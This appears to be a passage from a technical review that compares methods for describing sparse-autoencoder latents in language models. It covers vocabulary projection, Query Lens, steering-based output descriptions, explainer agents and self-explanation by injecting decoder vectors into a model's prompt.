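The largest gain is on the input side. In GPT-2 small, carrying the encoder vector back through the earlier layers raises input overlap from 8% to 39%. This may also explain an odd result from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found that the decoder vector did better than the encoder vector on a test of what activates a latent. The decoder vector also does better here with plain projection in GPT-2 small, but the encoder vector does better once Query Lens accounts for the earlier layers. The encoder vector seems to contain the information, but most of it doesn't show up when the vector is compared directly with token vectors.

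The gain is smaller on the output side. The decoder version of Query Lens has the highest output overlap in all four models, but its lead over the best TokenChange setting is larger than the margin of error only in GPT-2 small. Unlike TokenChange, it doesn't require choosing a value at which to hold the latent. The tuned lens, which replaces the later layers with a trained map, did no better than plain projection on this measure. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because it is trained on whole residual streams, which differ a lot from a single decoder vector.

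All the output overlaps are low. Even 15% is only about four of 25 tokens, so every method misses most of the tokens that steering moves furthest. This may be partly due to the measure, which is based on how far tokens move up the ranking, because a token already near the top can't move up far.

The lists from Query Lens are also easier to read. GPT-5 nano rated how well each list fits a single theme on a scale from 0 to 10. Depending on the model, the average rating for decoder vectors was 4.1 to 5.1 with plain projection and 5.3 to 7.0 with Query Lens. For one latent in Gemma 3 1B, projection gives the surname "Pohl" and a mixture of Japanese, Korean and German fragments, while Query Lens gives "Nicky", "Rhonda", "Pablo", "Rita" and other first names. So a latent with a jumbled projection may still have a describable effect on the output. But many of the Query Lens lists are still noisy,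 since a rating of 5 means that only about half the tokens support the main theme.

The benefit of Query Lens depends on depth. In layer 7 of Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, it raised output overlap from 1% to about 5%. In layer 22 it reached 16%, slightly below the 18% from plain projection. Few layers remain after layer 22, so there is little indirect effect to capture, and estimating it adds more noise than information. Keeping only the routes through at most one block did about as well as the full product in layers 7 and 13 and better in layers 17 and 22, so it is a sensible default.

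### One list for many contexts

These estimates are noisy because the Jacobians change with the surrounding text, so the same decoder vector can promote different tokens in different contexts. Lee and colleagues measured this variation as the share of the effect's average squared size that comes from variation around its mean. In Gemma 3 1B, the share was 0.89 in layer 7 and 0.20 in layer 22. A single list for a latent in layer 7 is therefore an average of effects that mostly differ from one another. The lists were still stable across separate samples of text, which is possible because averages over thousands of tokens can agree even when the individual effects don't.

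In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied how a latent's effect varies across contexts. They used three kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, removed it from each, and recorded how the logits of all tokens changed. If a latent's effect differed only in strength between contexts, these changes would all point in the same direction.

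Latents almost never had a consistent direction. Among latents from a test of factual recall, in which the model completes sentences such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of", only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had one. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the autoencoder, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over a few directions. As a possible explanation, Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent that represents France might raise the scores of other countries in one prompt and of other languages in another.

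The other group was latents active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying a made-up rule or translating. Only 3 of 239 had a consistent direction. This is less surprising, because a latent that helps the model copy has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. No fixed list of tokens would show what such a latent does, even though a person could describe it in a sentence.

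These results limit what a single list can describe. Vocabulary projection captures the direct effect, which ranks tokens the same way in every context. The total effect also includes the later layers' response, which varies with context, so a list that is right on average may be wrong for a particular prompt. Steering with the France latent could promote different words in different sentences, even if the latent's list is readable.

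Consistent effects may be more common than these counts suggest. Hoang and colleagues compared changes across the whole vocabulary, so two contexts could count as different even if the same few tokens changed most in both. They also studied only one layer near the middle of one model, and Lee and colleagues' figures suggest that effects vary less in later layers. More than half of the factual latents with enough data fitted none of the patterns Hoang and colleagues looked for, so the shape of these latents' effects is unknown.

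To know whether a latent's list of promoted tokens holds across contexts, a researcher has to observe the latent in several of them. Reference passages can show how the later layers' response to a decoder vector varies in ordinary text, but the most important contexts are those where the latent is naturally active, and finding those requires activation examples.

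## How do descriptions from outputs compare with descriptions from activating text?

Activating text gives a better description of what activates a latent, and promoted tokens usually give a better description of how the latent changes the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this by comparing the two approaches on several thousand latents. An explainer given both usually did better than with either alone. The advantage of promoted tokens in describing output effects is modest, though, and disappears in some dictionaries.

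### The experiment

Gur-Arieh and colleagues randomly sampled 40 latents per layer from several public dictionaries, giving 4,160 from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. Some of these dictionaries decompose the residual stream, and others decompose the output of a single feed-forward layer (MLP). They also tested 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

For the latents, the descriptions from activating text were Neuronpedia's existing labels. To check that these were typical, the researchers wrote new descriptions for 1,080 latents from the five passages that activate each one most. The new descriptions had an input score of 48% and the existing ones 46%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-4o mini was the explainer for every method, so differences in score should mostly reflect the evidence each method gave it.

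For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses a description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five unrelated ones. The researchers run all ten through the model and record the latent's highest activation in each. The description passes if the average is higher for the first five.

The output test has four steps:

1. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think" and "We", for up to 25 tokens each.
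2. It does this four times per prompt, with the latent held at two positive and two negative values. The researchers choose the values by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities, so that every latent gets a push of similar size.
3. The researchers repeat this with two other latents picked at random, which gives three sets of 12 texts.
4. A judge model picks the set that fits the description best, and the description passes if that is the right one.

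### The scores

Each cell below gives the input score and then the output score, in per cent, averaged over layers:

| Evidence | Gemma 2 2B, residual | Gemma 2 2B, MLP | Llama 3.1 8B, residual | GPT-2 small, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 44.4 / 44.1 |
| Projection | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 23.7 / 42.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 25.4 / 43.4 |
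| Projection and TokenChange | 53.1 / 63.0 | 24.3 / 46.6 | 20.9 / 67.4 | 29.2 / 44.2 |
| All three, evidence pooled | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 60.4 / 47.2 |
| All three, descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| Largest 95% margin of error | ±2.2 / ±2.2 | ±2.2 / ±2.2 | ±2.8 / ±2.8 | ±2.3 / ±2.4 |

On Gemma's residual latents, descriptions from projection score 7 points higher on the output test than descriptions from activating text, and those from TokenChange score 6 points higher. The scores overstate how often the judge recognised the right texts, because a random guess is correct a third of the time. If the judge guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the right texts, it recognised them for about 24% of latents with activating text, 35% with projection and 32% with TokenChange. The best method in the first column, which joins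 all three descriptions, reaches only about 50%.

Descriptions from outputs don't always get higher output scores than descriptions from activating text. On Llama's residual latents, projection is 8 points behind activating text, and TokenChange matches activating text. On GPT-2 small's residual latents, the three methods are within two points of each other. Projection has a clear lead on the Llama Instruct neurons, where it scores 46% against 37%. Its output score also improves from early to later layers.

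Descriptions from activating text score higher on the input test than descriptions from outputs in every set. For Gemma's residual latents, the lead over projection and TokenChange combined is only 3.5 points, and the margins of error overlap slightly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the output methods can often serve as a substitute that takes less compute. That is reasonable for these latents but not for most of the others they tested. The gap is 26 points on Gemma's MLP latents, and on GPT-2 small's MLP latents activating text scores 40% while the two output methods combined score 7%.

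### Combining the evidence

One way to combine the methods is to put five activating sentences and the token lists in a single prompt and have the explainer write a sentence or two about what triggers the latent and what it does. Another is to write the three descriptions separately and join them end to end. The researchers also tried having a language model summarise the three descriptions, but this did worse.

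Pooling raises the input score on Gemma's residual latents from 57% to 67%, so the token lists seem to contain information about inputs that is missing from five sentences. The same lists helped the researchers activate many latents that Neuronpedia marks as dead. But some of the gain in score may come from length, because a longer description gives Gemini more words to put in its sentences, and one activating word can be enough to pass.

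Joining the descriptions gives the highest output score in three of the four columns but a much lower input score than pooling. This is probably because Gemini has to divide its five sentences among three descriptions, two of them about outputs, which lowers the input score, while a high output score requires only one of the three to match the steered text.

On Gemma's residual latents, adding activating sentences to the projection list reduced the output score from 57% to 52%, probably because the description then contains less information about the output. Someone who only wants to steer would do better to keep the description from outputs separate from the one from activating text.

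### How often the two descriptions agree

To see how the descriptions differ, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read those from activating text and from projection for 100 latents in Gemma 2 2B, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

| Relation | Share | Example from activating text | Example from projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Storytelling genres such as horror, drama and fantasy | Storytelling genres, especially drama, horror and suspense |
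| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection, identity and literary themes |

In the composition group, the two descriptions make sense together. A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes the example latent as most active on words like "Election" and "Inauguration" and as promoting words like "day" and "year". The latent therefore helps the model write "election year" or "inauguration day", which a person would be unlikely to work out from only one of the descriptions.

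The other groups are less clear-cut. "Abstraction" means the projection gives a broader concept than the activating text. But birdwatching is arguably narrower than bird species and wildlife, and another reader might have called that pair similar. The "different" example is the latent whose TokenChange description centres on the word "general", so the mismatch may come from the explainer's embellishments.

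The sample also favours agreement, because the researchers read only descriptions that had passed both tests. Two descriptions that each fit a latent's activating text and its effect on outputs are more likely to resemble each other. Disagreement is therefore probably more common among latents in general.

A later study, *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found differences between input and output meanings more often. It used an AI agent to describe the input and output sides of each latent separately. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both sides, 70.7% had input and output meanings that weren't equivalent. For example, one latent is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The two studies defined similarity differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but in both studies a single label would have been incomplete for most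 latents.

### Weaknesses of the two tests

The input test checks only whether the latent's average activation is higher on the activating sentences than on the neutral ones. Suppose the latent stays at zero on all the neutral sentences and four of the five activating ones, and one token in the fifth has an activation of 0.5. The averages are 0.1 and 0, so the description passes, even though it was wrong about four of the five activating sentences and the latent activated only weakly on the other.

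The test also does little to penalise descriptions that are too broad. The neutral sentences are about unrelated subjects, so "business" could pass as the description of a latent for the phrase "bidding war". Sentences about related subjects that shouldn't activate the latent would expose the problem, and Liu and colleagues include such sentences in their own input score.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. Some of the noise arises because half the texts come from holding the latent at negative values, which may not produce the opposite of its usual effect. In their example for a latent about epidemics and invasions, all six texts from positive values mention an epidemic, a crisis or an emergency. The six from negative values are about films, software and other unrelated things, so they give the judge no useful evidence.

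Whether a label passes a steering test could also depend on the steering strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose activating text suggests disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they added a moderate amount of the latent's decoder vector, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those texts were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

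It is unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for more among 50 latents and found none, but strong steering had damaged the text too much for the search to be informative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their output test on 800 Gemma latents with stronger steering and got similar scores, which suggests that their overall result doesn't depend much on the strength they chose.

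A more basic objection is that the output test resembles the evidence used to write the output descriptions. Projection lists words that the latent promotes, and the judge is told to look for words and themes from the description in the steered text. The test is fair for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't establish that output descriptions are better in general.

As in the automatic test, six graduate students who rated descriptions of 100 Gemma latents preferred activating text on the input side, projection on the output side and pooled evidence on both. Projection's advantage on the output side was slightly smaller than in the automatic test. The researchers think this may be because people struggle to spot subtle changes across many texts. In a separate check on 100 latents, the judge model was better than three graduate students at picking out the steered set.

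The first version of the paper lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and the revised version lists GPT-4o mini, but the scores are the same, so it is unclear which model produced them. In both versions the explainer was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A stronger explainer might write better descriptions from either kind of evidence, so the gaps in the table may not hold for current models.

### Better descriptions from activating text

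The descriptions from activating text could also be better, because their explainer answers only once and never learns whether it was right. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that tests its own hypotheses:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten passages that activate a latent most and proposes four hypotheses about what it detects.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a sentence that should activate the latent, and the system measures the actual activation.
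3. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another sentence.
4. It combines the accepted hypotheses into a final description, which can list several separate triggers.

For example, a one-shot explanation of a latent in Qwen3-4B was "English negative contractions". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", saw no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports similar errors in two Neuronpedia labels. Texts written to match each label didn't activate the latent at all.

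Han and colleagues compared the agent with one-shot explanations that GPT-5 wrote from the same kind of passages, so any gain should come from the testing rather than a better model. Their generation score counts a sentence only if it reaches half the highest activation in the ten passages, which is much stricter than only requiring one value to exceed another. Across four layers of Gemma 2 2B, the average generation score was 42% for the one-shot explanations and 72% for the agent. The simulation score rose only from 0.67 to 0.74. These results are encouraging, but they cover just ten latents per layer, and the agent tests its explanations on something very like the generation score as it works.

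These gains are all on the input side, and some evidence suggests that they don't carry over to the output. For the Llama Instruct neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested descriptions from the research group Transluce. Its pipeline writes several candidate descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score. These extra steps raised the input score from 86% to 90%, but the output score rose only from 37% to 39%, which is still 7 points below the output score for projection.

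Parkhamchuk and Payne looked at how often explanations from activating text go wrong. They reviewed explanations of the first 50 latents in a layer 20 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had written using EleutherAI's pipeline. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 failed:

- 7 didn't match the range of text that activates the latent, mostly by being too broad or too narrow.
- 7 described input patterns for latents that seemed easier to define by their output.
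- 3 were unclear or too long.
- 2 were factually wrong.

Seven out of 50 is 14%, but with a sample this small, the true share for that dictionary could plausibly be from 7% to 26%. The share may be lower in earlier layers, because layer 20 is late in a 26-layer model and direct effects on the output are strongest in late layers.

Fixing this kind of failure can lower an explainer's score on the common metrics. One of the latents anticipates words related to applications. A human expert's description of this behavior had a detection score of 55%, while the pipeline's description of the input pattern scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent that could steer the model and inspect promoted tokens, but it rarely used those tools because the results didn't improve its score. On 27 latents, it averaged 81.6% across three scores that all test what activates a latent, compared with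 83.8% for the one-shot pipeline and 67.6% for human experts. Other agents, including SAGE and the one in *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, have done better than one-shot explanations, so this agent's weak result may be partly due to its design.

### Agents that test both sides

Liu and colleagues' agent, DAFI, has separate scores for the input description, the output description and an account of how the two are related. It steers the latent in contexts where the latent is naturally active, rather than on random prompts as TokenChange does, and revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds.

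On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. Unlike the pass rates above, this score measures how much of the total rise in logits the description covers, minus a penalty for wrongly including suppressed tokens. TokenChange's low score suggests that a one-shot summary of a token list often leaves out much of what the latent promotes. But the comparison overstates how much better DAFI's evidence is, because DAFI revises its descriptions in response to the same scores, while TokenChange gets a single attempt. DAFI also uses about 160 times as many language model tokens per latent.

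DAFI's input score was 91.4% when it started from Neuronpedia's passages, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. DAFI still scored 88.5% when it started without a corpus. In place of passages, its agent put each token in the vocabulary after the marker that begins a text and recorded which ones activated the latent. Much of the advantage of activating text on the input side may therefore come from measuring activations, which doesn't require searching a corpus.

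## Can a model describe a decoder vector inserted into its own prompt?

A model often can, if the vector is first multiplied by a suitable number. When Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this with a dictionary for Gemma 2B, the model's descriptions matched existing labels about half the time, and some of the mismatches occurred because of problems with the labels. But the right multiplier varies between latents, and the wrong one can lead the model to write a fluent definition of something else.

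### From activations to decoder vectors

Researchers first used the method on activations from ordinary text. In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) relied on a language model's ability to summarise a message in its prompt. They asked LLaMA-2-70B-Chat for a summary, but put a placeholder token, repeated five times, where the message would go. At layer 3, they replaced the residual stream at the placeholders with a vector from the model's processing of another text, so the model had to summarise the vector.

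To test this, they took vectors from descriptions of scenes in text-based games and had the model choose between two possible states of an object in the scene. It chose correctly 60 to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear classifier needed about 100 training examples to do as well.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general scheme for such experiments. A researcher picks a source vector and then makes five more choices: the target prompt, the position in it, the target model, the layer, and a mapping to apply to the vector before inserting it. The logit lens is one combination of these choices, and self-explanation is another:

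| Choice | Logit lens | Self-explanation of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Source vector | Residual stream at an intermediate layer | Decoder vector |
| Mapping | None | Multiplication by the injection scale |
| Target prompt | The original text | A question about the meaning of "X" |
| Position | The original position | Every "X" |
| Target model | The same model | The same model |
| Target layer | The last | An early one |

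In one of their experiments, the target prompt listed three subjects with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder for a fourth. The source vectors came from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. The model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the vector from layer 1 or 2, a royal title when given the one from layer 4, and Diana herself when given the one from layer 6. The model evidently used what was in each vector, since the target prompt was about other subjects.

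A decoder vector can stand in for a word because a transformer represents the word as a vector at its position, and later positions get information about the word from that vector through attention. Any vector with the same number of dimensions can replace it, but whether the model can interpret the replacement depends on directions keeping roughly the same meaning from layer to layer, which the logit lens also assumes. Chen and colleagues found that inserting the vector before about layer 20 generally worked best. They suggest that a vector inserted later has too few layers left to influence the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

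A decoder vector is less natural to insert into a prompt than an activation, because an activation is a complete residual stream vector and a decoder vector is only one component of such a vector. A decoder vector also has no natural length until its latent is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that inserting even a real activation into a different prompt can push the model outside its normal range.

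### Asking what "X" means

Kharlapenko and colleagues describe a latent in five steps:

1. They write a prompt in which a user asks for the meaning of the word "X". The model's reply is already under way and stops just after "is", at an opening quotation mark.
2. They multiply the latent's decoder vector by an injection scale.
3. They run the model and, at layer 2, replace the residual stream at each "X" with the scaled vector.
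4. The model completes the definition.
5. They repeat this at other scales and choose among the answers. Their evaluation used 32 scales from 0 to 200.

Writing the start of the model's reply makes it hard for the model to do anything except define the word. Inserting the vector at the input embedding, before the first layer, also works. The prompt is now a common starting point, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses a version of it as an untrained baseline.

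The examples in Kharlapenko and colleagues' post include latents for abstract patterns, such as a repeated word, a pair of names or a pair of opposites. A list of promoted tokens would describe a latent for repetition poorly, as it does latents for copying. But a commenter reported that many of the complex examples didn't replicate, even in the researchers' own notebook. The latent for opposites, for instance, produced references to the People's Republic of China. The commenter thought a mix-up over models or layers might be responsible.

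### Choosing the injection scale

The model gives contradictory definitions when the injection scale is too small. When the scale is too large, the definitions become generic, and the model may write only that "X" is a word or phrase for some specific thing.

A likely reason lies in the architecture. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size, so the first layer after the insertion receives the same input at any scale above zero. The scale matters afterwards, when the layers add their own outputs to the inserted vector. Suppose the decoder vector has length 1 and the next few layers add a vector of length 20. At scale 2, the inserted vector is only a tenth as long as the added vector, which dominates the sum. At scale 200, the inserted vector is ten times as long, so the early layers can hardly change it and may be unable to turn it into the kind of representation the model has for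 an ordinary word.

Reading the answers at every scale would take too long for a whole dictionary, so Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for a way to choose the scale automatically. They tried two measures:

- **Self-similarity** is the cosine similarity between the decoder vector and the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, measured at layer 16. If the model has picked up the vector's meaning, some of it should have reached this position, where the answer begins. The trouble is that self-similarity keeps rising past the best scale, even as the answers become generic.
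- **First-token entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer. It tends to rise at large scales, which helps to detect generic answers, and it often has a dip between scales 30 and 50 that coincides with the best answer. But its lowest value is usually at a smaller scale and sometimes at zero, where the model hasn't received the vector at all. A model can be sure of its first word for reasons unrelated to the latent.

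They therefore combined the two, after putting them on a common range:

$$\text{composite}(s) = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity}(s) - (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{entropy}(s)$$

Here *s* is the injection scale and *α* sets the balance between the measures. An invented example with *α* = 0.5 shows how the combination can work when neither measure does:

| Injection scale | Self-similarity | Entropy | Composite |
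|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

Self-similarity alone gives a scale of 150 and entropy alone gives 10, but the composite gives 40. The composite ranked the best scale in its top three much more often than either measure alone. The researchers didn't tune *α* much, and they note that random spikes in the curves can lead to the wrong scale under the formula where a person would still see the right peak.

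A low peak in self-similarity also suggests that the method has probably failed on a latent, but this check can raise false alarms and miss failures. One latent, which seems to refer from "the first" to "the second" of two things, had low self-similarity even though the model captured some of its meaning. The model got the meaning of another latent, related to "Sara" and "trace", wrong despite its high self-similarity.

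The threshold also varies by layer, though Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that a value above about 0.01 generally means success. That value is low, because in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional residual stream, about a third of random directions would have a cosine similarity above 0.01 with a given decoder vector.

Matching the vector's length to that of the residual stream is simpler than trying several scales. Meng and colleagues do this for their fine-tuned explainer, adding a vector whose length is a fixed multiple of the residual stream's average length at the insertion positions. A model without this fine-tuning still needs a search over scales, even when the vectors have equal lengths. Pepper and colleagues gave all their vectors the same length but had to try several scales for each because the best one varied.

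### How the descriptions compare with existing labels

The main evaluation covered half the latents in a layer 6 dictionary for Gemma 2B, excluding those with low self-similarity. Llama 70B judged whether the self-explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's labels. Agreement was about 51% when Kharlapenko and colleagues used all 32 answers for each latent and about 54% when they kept only the three with the highest composite scores. Discarding the other 29 answers did not reduce agreement, perhaps because many of them were wrong and confused the judge.

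They then read 100 randomly chosen cases in which the judge had found a disagreement, and sorted them twice, once leniently and once strictly. Only the lenient sort accepted a self-explanation that conveyed the right concept without naming it. For example, one latent is most active on the word "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Its existing label identifies the word, and the self-explanation gives the word's broader meaning.

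| Verdict on 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the self-explanation is right | 33 | 20 |
| Only the label is right | 9 | 21 |
| Both are right | 30 | 29 |
| Both are right, but the good self-explanation is outside the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 15 |
| The latent is hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Self-explanation does much better than the labels on the lenient reading. On the strict reading they are about equal, with 59 self-explanations and 60 labels correct. But ten of those 59 self-explanations are of little use to someone who reads only the top three answers, and excluding them leaves 49 correct, compared with 60 labels.

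Both descriptions were right in more than a third of the cases the judge marked as disagreements, so the judge was too strict. If it rarely marked real disagreements as agreements, the true rate of agreement would be closer to 70% than 51%.

These counts don't measure either method's accuracy across the dictionary, because the sample contains only latents on which the judge found disagreement. Where the judge found agreement, both descriptions could be right or could share an error. The sample also excludes the latents that the researchers had discarded for low self-similarity, which self-explanation probably handles worst.

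The labels were also a weak baseline. Neuronpedia had generated them with GPT-3.5, which saw only a few of each latent's top-activating passages. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison less than fair. They also judged which descriptions were right themselves, and in reply to a comment they called their judgement a "potentially very inaccurate" proxy for accuracy. They based it on passages from different levels of activation, so the evaluation relied on activating text even though the method doesn't need it.

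### Latents for a string of letters

The method has particular trouble with latents that respond to spelling. Latent 14054 is active only on words that begin with "Char". When Kharlapenko and colleagues prompted the model for the latent's meaning, some answers were about gifts, apparently from "charity", and others were about something beautiful or pleasant, apparently from "charming". Because the model is prompted for a meaning, it gives the meaning of a word that fits, and a reader couldn't tell from these answers that the latent responds to four letters.

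To address this, they use a second prompt that asks the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written. The reply already contains the first three repetitions, and the model has to fill in the fourth. This works to some extent, including on the "Char" latent. It also makes failure easier to notice, because when the prompt fails, the model usually outputs a blank or the word "repeat", copied from the prompt. But the two prompts tend to have similar self-similarity curves, so if the first fails because the model didn't pick up the vector, the second seldom helps.

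The placeholder letter X can affect the answer, because a vector inserted at layer 2 leaves the original token in the earlier layers, where later positions can still attend to it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspected this kind of contamination when their descriptions got worse as they inserted vectors at later layers. The reader who tried to replicate the examples noticed that the answers drifted towards letters of the alphabet at large scales. Replacing "X" with a token for unreadable text and shortening the prompt gave the exact string "char" about 80% of the time, by the reader's estimate, though many of the answers still attached a wrong meaning to it. Inserting the vector at the input embedding, as Pepper and colleagues do, removes the placeholder completely.

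The same reader inserted the vector into passages that activate the latent, in place of the activating word, and got "compile" at every scale from 10 to 100. However, this method requires activation examples, and the model may have guessed the missing word from the rest of the sentence.

### Why wrong answers are hard to detect

A model that has to define a word will produce a definition whether or not it has understood the vector. Pepper and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.1 8B, with a latent that is active on code for handling events, such as a function that runs when a user clicks a button. The last column gives the generation score of each answer:

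| Injection scale | Untrained model's answer | Texts that activate the latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small hill or mound of earth, perhaps a burial site | 0% |
| 2 | A device that detects and reports an event, such as an alarm | 17% |
| 3 | A formal meeting or announcement | 3% |

Only the second answer is close to correct, but all three would look plausible in a dictionary, so someone who saw just one would have no reason to doubt it. This latent was chosen to show the problem clearly, so most cases may be less extreme.

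Part of the problem is that the model can produce a full answer from very little information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion can add information that wasn't in the vector. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied this with activations from text about countries, athletes, companies and the like. When the model describing an activation had learned something that the source model had not, its answers often drew on its own training. In self-explanation the two are the same model, but it can still turn a faint trace of "char" into a definition of charity. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) also finds that a model's own biases limit how faithful such descriptions can be, and proposes correcting these biases by adjusting the logits during generation.

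Chen and colleagues use a "relevancy score" as a partial check. It compares the probability of each word in the answer with and without the inserted vector. If the answer is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may account only for "Mount Everest", while the rest is what the model would normally write after that name. The score can identify such padding, but it can't show that the model has understood the vector correctly. A vector inserted at the wrong scale could make "hill" much more likely even if the vector has nothing to do with hills.

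The generation score is a stronger check, and it doesn't require a corpus. Kharlapenko and colleagues had an automatic scoring pipeline but found it too slow to run on several explanations per latent. Pepper and colleagues later ran the generation test on Llama 3.1 8B, and only about a third of the texts written from the untrained model's best descriptions activated the latent.

An inserted vector can also change the model's behaviour so that it doesn't give an explanation. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* applies self-explanation to a direction that makes Phi-3 Mini refuse requests. The model gave sensible definitions such as "not interested" at moderate scales, but refused to explain the word at large ones. A person could learn something about the direction from that refusal, but an automatic pipeline would probably record it as a failed explanation or, worse,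 as a description of the direction.

### Steering a model that is looking at a blank image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, adapted the method to images. They used Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, each of which combines an image encoder with a language model that receives the encoder's output. They trained dictionaries of 8,192 latents on the encoders and described each latent as follows:

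1. They give the model a plain white image.
2. Partway through the encoder, they add the latent's decoder vector, multiplied by a constant, at every position in the image.
3. They tell the language model that the image highlights some element, and ask it to describe that element in one sentence.

The setting is more favourable than Kharlapenko and colleagues' in one respect, because the language model has already been trained to describe what the encoder produces, whereas nothing in Gemma 2B's training prepared it to define a decoder vector. The researchers chose the multiplier using a separate set of 500 latents.

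They compared these descriptions with ones the same model wrote from the five images that most activate each latent. One version masked every part of an image where the latent was inactive, while the other marked the active parts with a heatmap and left the rest visible. A third method steered the encoder while the model processed the top images.

Each cell below gives two percentages. The first is the overlap between the area where the latent is active and the area that a segmentation model picks out from the description. The second is the chance that an image generated from the description activates the latent more than a random photograph does, so guessing would give 50%.

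| Evidence | Gemma 3, middle layer | Gemma 3, later layer | InternVL3, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 21.1 / 67.5 | 20.4 / 77.3 | 22.0 / 65.5 |
| Top images with masks | 21.1 / 72.3 | 19.4 / 78.2 | 22.4 / 76.8 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 19.8 / 79.1 | 18.6 / 85.7 | 20.1 / 77.5 |
| Steering and masks | 21.6 / 78.8 | 19.6 / 81.0 | 22.8 / 82.3 |
| Steering and heatmaps | 20.3 / 83.8 | 18.3 / 90.8 | 20.3 / 83.3 |

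Steering alone matches the top images on overlap but scores 1 to 12 points lower on generated images. The descriptions depend on the latent. When Ferrando and colleagues inserted random vectors of the same length for 1,000 latents, the second score fell from 69% to 44%, slightly worse than guessing.

Steering has an advantage over top images when those images share something irrelevant. For one latent, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of a dense cluster of thin branches with berries. Photographs of birds often include branches, and an explainer that sees the whole photograph tends to name the bird.

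The researchers looked for this error among the 300 latents with the largest difference in overlap between the two methods. For InternVL3, in 42% of cases with heatmaps, the explainer named an animal where steering had described a background. With masks, which hide most of the bird, this happened in only 6% of cases. The error was most likely to appear in these latents, so it must be less common in the whole dictionary.

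Larger language models gave better descriptions, with steady gains in Gemma 3 from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. But the largest could still be confidently wrong. Shown the white image without steering, it described a stylised bird in flight, while the two smaller models correctly described a blank white space. A vector too weak to have any effect could therefore still get a vivid description.

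Comparing a latent's description from top images with its description from steering is one way to catch such errors. In both Gemma 3 and InternVL3, top-image descriptions tended to score better with generated images when they more closely resembled the steering descriptions. Kharlapenko and colleagues likewise recommend reading self-explanations alongside existing labels, because the two methods make different mistakes.

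## What does fine-tuning a model to explain decoder vectors add?

A fine-tuned explainer describes decoder vectors much more accurately than a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, and it doesn't need a separate injection scale for each latent. In some tests, its descriptions beat labels that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from activating text. But training it requires labels derived from activating text, so it avoids the corpus search only for latents outside the training set.

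Three studies have trained explainers on Neuronpedia's labels. Pepper and colleagues' adapters transform only the inserted vector and leave the explainer unchanged, but these studies change its weights:

| Study | How the vector enters | What training changes | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Replaces a placeholder at the input embedding | The whole explainer, or small additions to its weights | Labels |
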